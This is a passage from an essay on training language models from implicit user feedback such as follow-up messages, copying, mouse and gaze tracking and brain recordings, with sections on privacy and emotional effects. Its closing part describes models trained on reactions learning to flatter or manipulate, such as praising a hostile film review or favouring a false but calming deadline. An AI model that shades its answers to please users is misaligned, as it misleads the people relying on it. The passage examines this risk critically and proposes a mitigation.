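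Search engines have long used clicks to learn which results users prefer. This is harder with a language model, because users seldom click links in its answers, and a click may only mean that they wanted to check a claim. WildFeedback instead uses the messages people send after an answer. ImplicitRM, a 2026 method, uses clicks and copying, and tries to correct for the biases in such data.

A follow-up message can be far more informative than a brain signal. If a tenant replies, "My lease says thirty days, not ten," she has identified the error, explained it and corrected it at no cost to the developer. But "Thanks, I'll write to him today" shows only that she trusts the answer. A further question might mean that the first answer was useful or confusing.

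Most users give no such reply, and it is tempting to count their silence as approval. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with an answer, and 1% of those rate it, compared with 3% of the dissatisfied. These are the shares among users who rate and users who don't:

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 70% | 30% |
| Users who leave a rating | 44% | 56% |
| Users who stay silent | 70.4% | 29.6% |

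The ratings make the answer look unpopular because dissatisfied users are more likely to leave one. If a user leaves no rating, the estimated chance that they were satisfied rises only from 70% to 70.4%. A developer who treated every user who left no rating as satisfied would misjudge about 30% of them.

The absence of a positive action, such as copying text, is just as ambiguous. A tenant may copy a draft letter but not the advice about photographs, even though both were useful. If developers counted uncopied text as a failure, the policy would learn to write letters instead of advice.

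Mouse tracking has the advantage of covering people who do nothing else. In the mouse-and-gaze study, the classifier without gaze data correctly predicted 60.9% of workers' preferences between their current answer and the previous one. This comparison is closer to ordinary chat than one between two answers shown side by side. By the earlier formula, again assuming random errors, recordings from 100 users would be worth about five labels, somewhat more than the one to three ratings those users would probably leave.

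### Privacy and emotional effect

The cheapest signals to record are also the easiest to collect in secret. A website can track the mouse without any visible sign, and an ordinary webcam is enough for rough eye tracking. Chang and colleagues obtained consent, did not record video, and anonymised the workers before releasing the data. They warn that their results might encourage companies to track users without consent.

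Brain recordings raise a further problem because nobody can list everything they contain. Zhang and colleagues call for encryption, informed consent and safeguards against decoding private thoughts or emotions. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* presents the possibility of using future discoveries to extract new signals from today's recordings as an advantage. But an annotator who agrees to have her satisfaction measured may therefore later reveal something about her health or mood. Annotators who depend on the work may also feel unable to refuse recording.

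A reward based on people's reactions could also train a model to manipulate them. Harada and Oseki trained a model to be positive, then gave it the beginning of a hostile review that asked whether "we really need a 77-minute film to tell us" something. The model finished the question, answered "Absolutely!" and added praise. Emotional tone can easily displace content, and a model that advised tenants the same way would hide bad news.

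The danger is greater when the reward comes from the listener's emotions, because a policy trained to calm the tenant would favour the false deadline. Measuring her reaction more accurately would strengthen that incentive, since the false deadline really would calm her.

Furman and colleagues recognise that the boundary between empathic and persuasive computing is an ethical problem for RLbF. They also hope that conversations with users will supply recordings for better decoders. The same process could make a company better at influencing people's emotions. If the model's skills persist as the researchers hypothesise, this could include people who never wear electrodes. As with live ratings, a developer could reduce the risk by using the recordings only to choose passages for an expert to check, so that the policy received no reward for making users feel better.
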